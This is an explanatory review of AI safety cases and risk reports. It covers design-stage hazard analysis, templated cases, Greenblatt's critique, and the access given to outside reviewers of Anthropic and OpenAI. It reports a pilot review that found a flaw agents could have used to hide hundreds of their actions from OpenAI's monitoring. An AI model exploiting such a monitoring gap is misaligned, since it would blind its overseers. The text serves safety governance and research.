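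1. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and change the design when they find a hazard.
2. Writers on AI mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy.
3. A developer who starts at that point can report finding no problem, but can't show that anyone designed the system to avoid it.
4. The success of safety cases elsewhere is therefore a poor reason to trust these ones.

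AI models have been compared with aircraft engines. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. An AI company might similarly consider a new type of model that performs better but whose reasoning people can't read. The company can still choose another design before it trains the model. If it goes ahead, its safety team will have to look for bad behaviour without being able to read the reasoning.

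Feakins and colleagues accept that some previous work, including that of Buhl and colleagues, briefly discusses the whole life of a system. Developers have also begun to gather evidence earlier. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers monitoring of training data and the simulated environments in which a model learns. This partly answers the criticism, but monitoring training for signs of problems is different from choosing a safer training method.

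AI developers can't yet design a model's behaviour as engineers design an engine. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. They therefore have to rely more on tests. They should still look for hazards beforehand, because deciding what data to leave out is much easier before training than after it.

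In January 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed building AI safety cases from standard parts. They classify claims, arguments and evidence, and provide templates for combining them. Four patterns deal with common difficulties: capabilities that appear only in testing, the lack of a known right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that helps to evaluate bids for contracts. Nobody has an answer key for which bid should win, so developers can instead argue that the system is no worse than the existing process. Lee and colleagues recognise that this argument is weak when nobody has certified the existing process, which is often the case. If human evaluators favour familiar companies, a system with the same bias will pass.

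The proposal also includes software to help developers write a case, a validator for government bodies or accredited assessors, and a registry that keeps every version. Keeping versions matters when a product depends on another company's model, because that company may change the model without notice. Templates would make cases easier to compare and missing parts easier to spot, but they wouldn't prevent false statements of fact like those in the Nimrod safety case.

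### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, worries that writing safety cases will make developers worse at finding danger. He reasons as follows:

1. People who write a safety case have to argue that a model is safe.
2. An AI company would very probably go ahead even if nobody could write a good case, so its staff will be under pressure to make a weak case look good.
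3. People in that position are less likely to look for evidence of danger.
4. Companies should therefore concentrate on risk reports, which collect the evidence on both sides for outside experts to comment on.

Critics have long complained of confirmation bias in safety cases, but the bias is more serious when a bad case can't prevent deployment. A nuclear plant needs a licence, so a bad case can keep it closed. If an AI company will release its model anyway, a bad case may only reassure people.

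Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint is really about paper safety. They are right about the purpose of a safety case, but Greenblatt is predicting what AI companies will do. The Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to find hazards, and it missed serious ones.

Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety case will be biased, and want others to argue against them, as a prosecutor argues against a defence lawyer. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. This could work well, provided the critics can see the same evidence as the writers.

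A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubts that the name matters, because staff who would leave dangers out of a safety case would also leave them out of a risk report. Anthropic's report gives this view some support. It has a section on its own limitations, as Greenblatt would want, but all eight of its main claims about misalignment are reassuring.

Greenblatt also considers the objection that risk reports shift the burden of proof. If a company only has to present evidence, people may treat a lack of evidence of danger as permission to go ahead. He agrees that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and suggests including a safety case in the risk report so that critics can attack it. The remaining disagreement, about which document should come first, is fairly small.

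### Who checks, and what they can see

Most of the published outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its access has varied a good deal, even within 2026.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, in Anthropic's August report | An internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts, but did neither |
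| METR on automated research, in the same report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could say whether this affected its findings |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had |

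Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can criticise its reasoning but can't check whether it leaves out something important. This matters for the claim about unknown misalignment, which depends on what Anthropic did and didn't find in its records.

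Reviewers with more access have disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report from February 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its view that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

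The public can't check all of METR's reasoning. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the published version of the study omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The OpenAI review was a three-week pilot with one researcher from each nonprofit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They would have been unlikely to find it from a written description of the system. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

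Companies can also arrange reviews from within. Anthropic's report includes an assessment by Claude, which has little independence because the report is about Claude models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the whole report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August edition.

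AI companies, outside experts and the Trump administration have all promoted independent evaluation as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down. But The Straits Times reports that companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals, which gives the companies a reason to limit what evaluators see. As of February 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how frontier AI developers should assess confidence in a safety case, so two reviewers could judge the same case by different methods.
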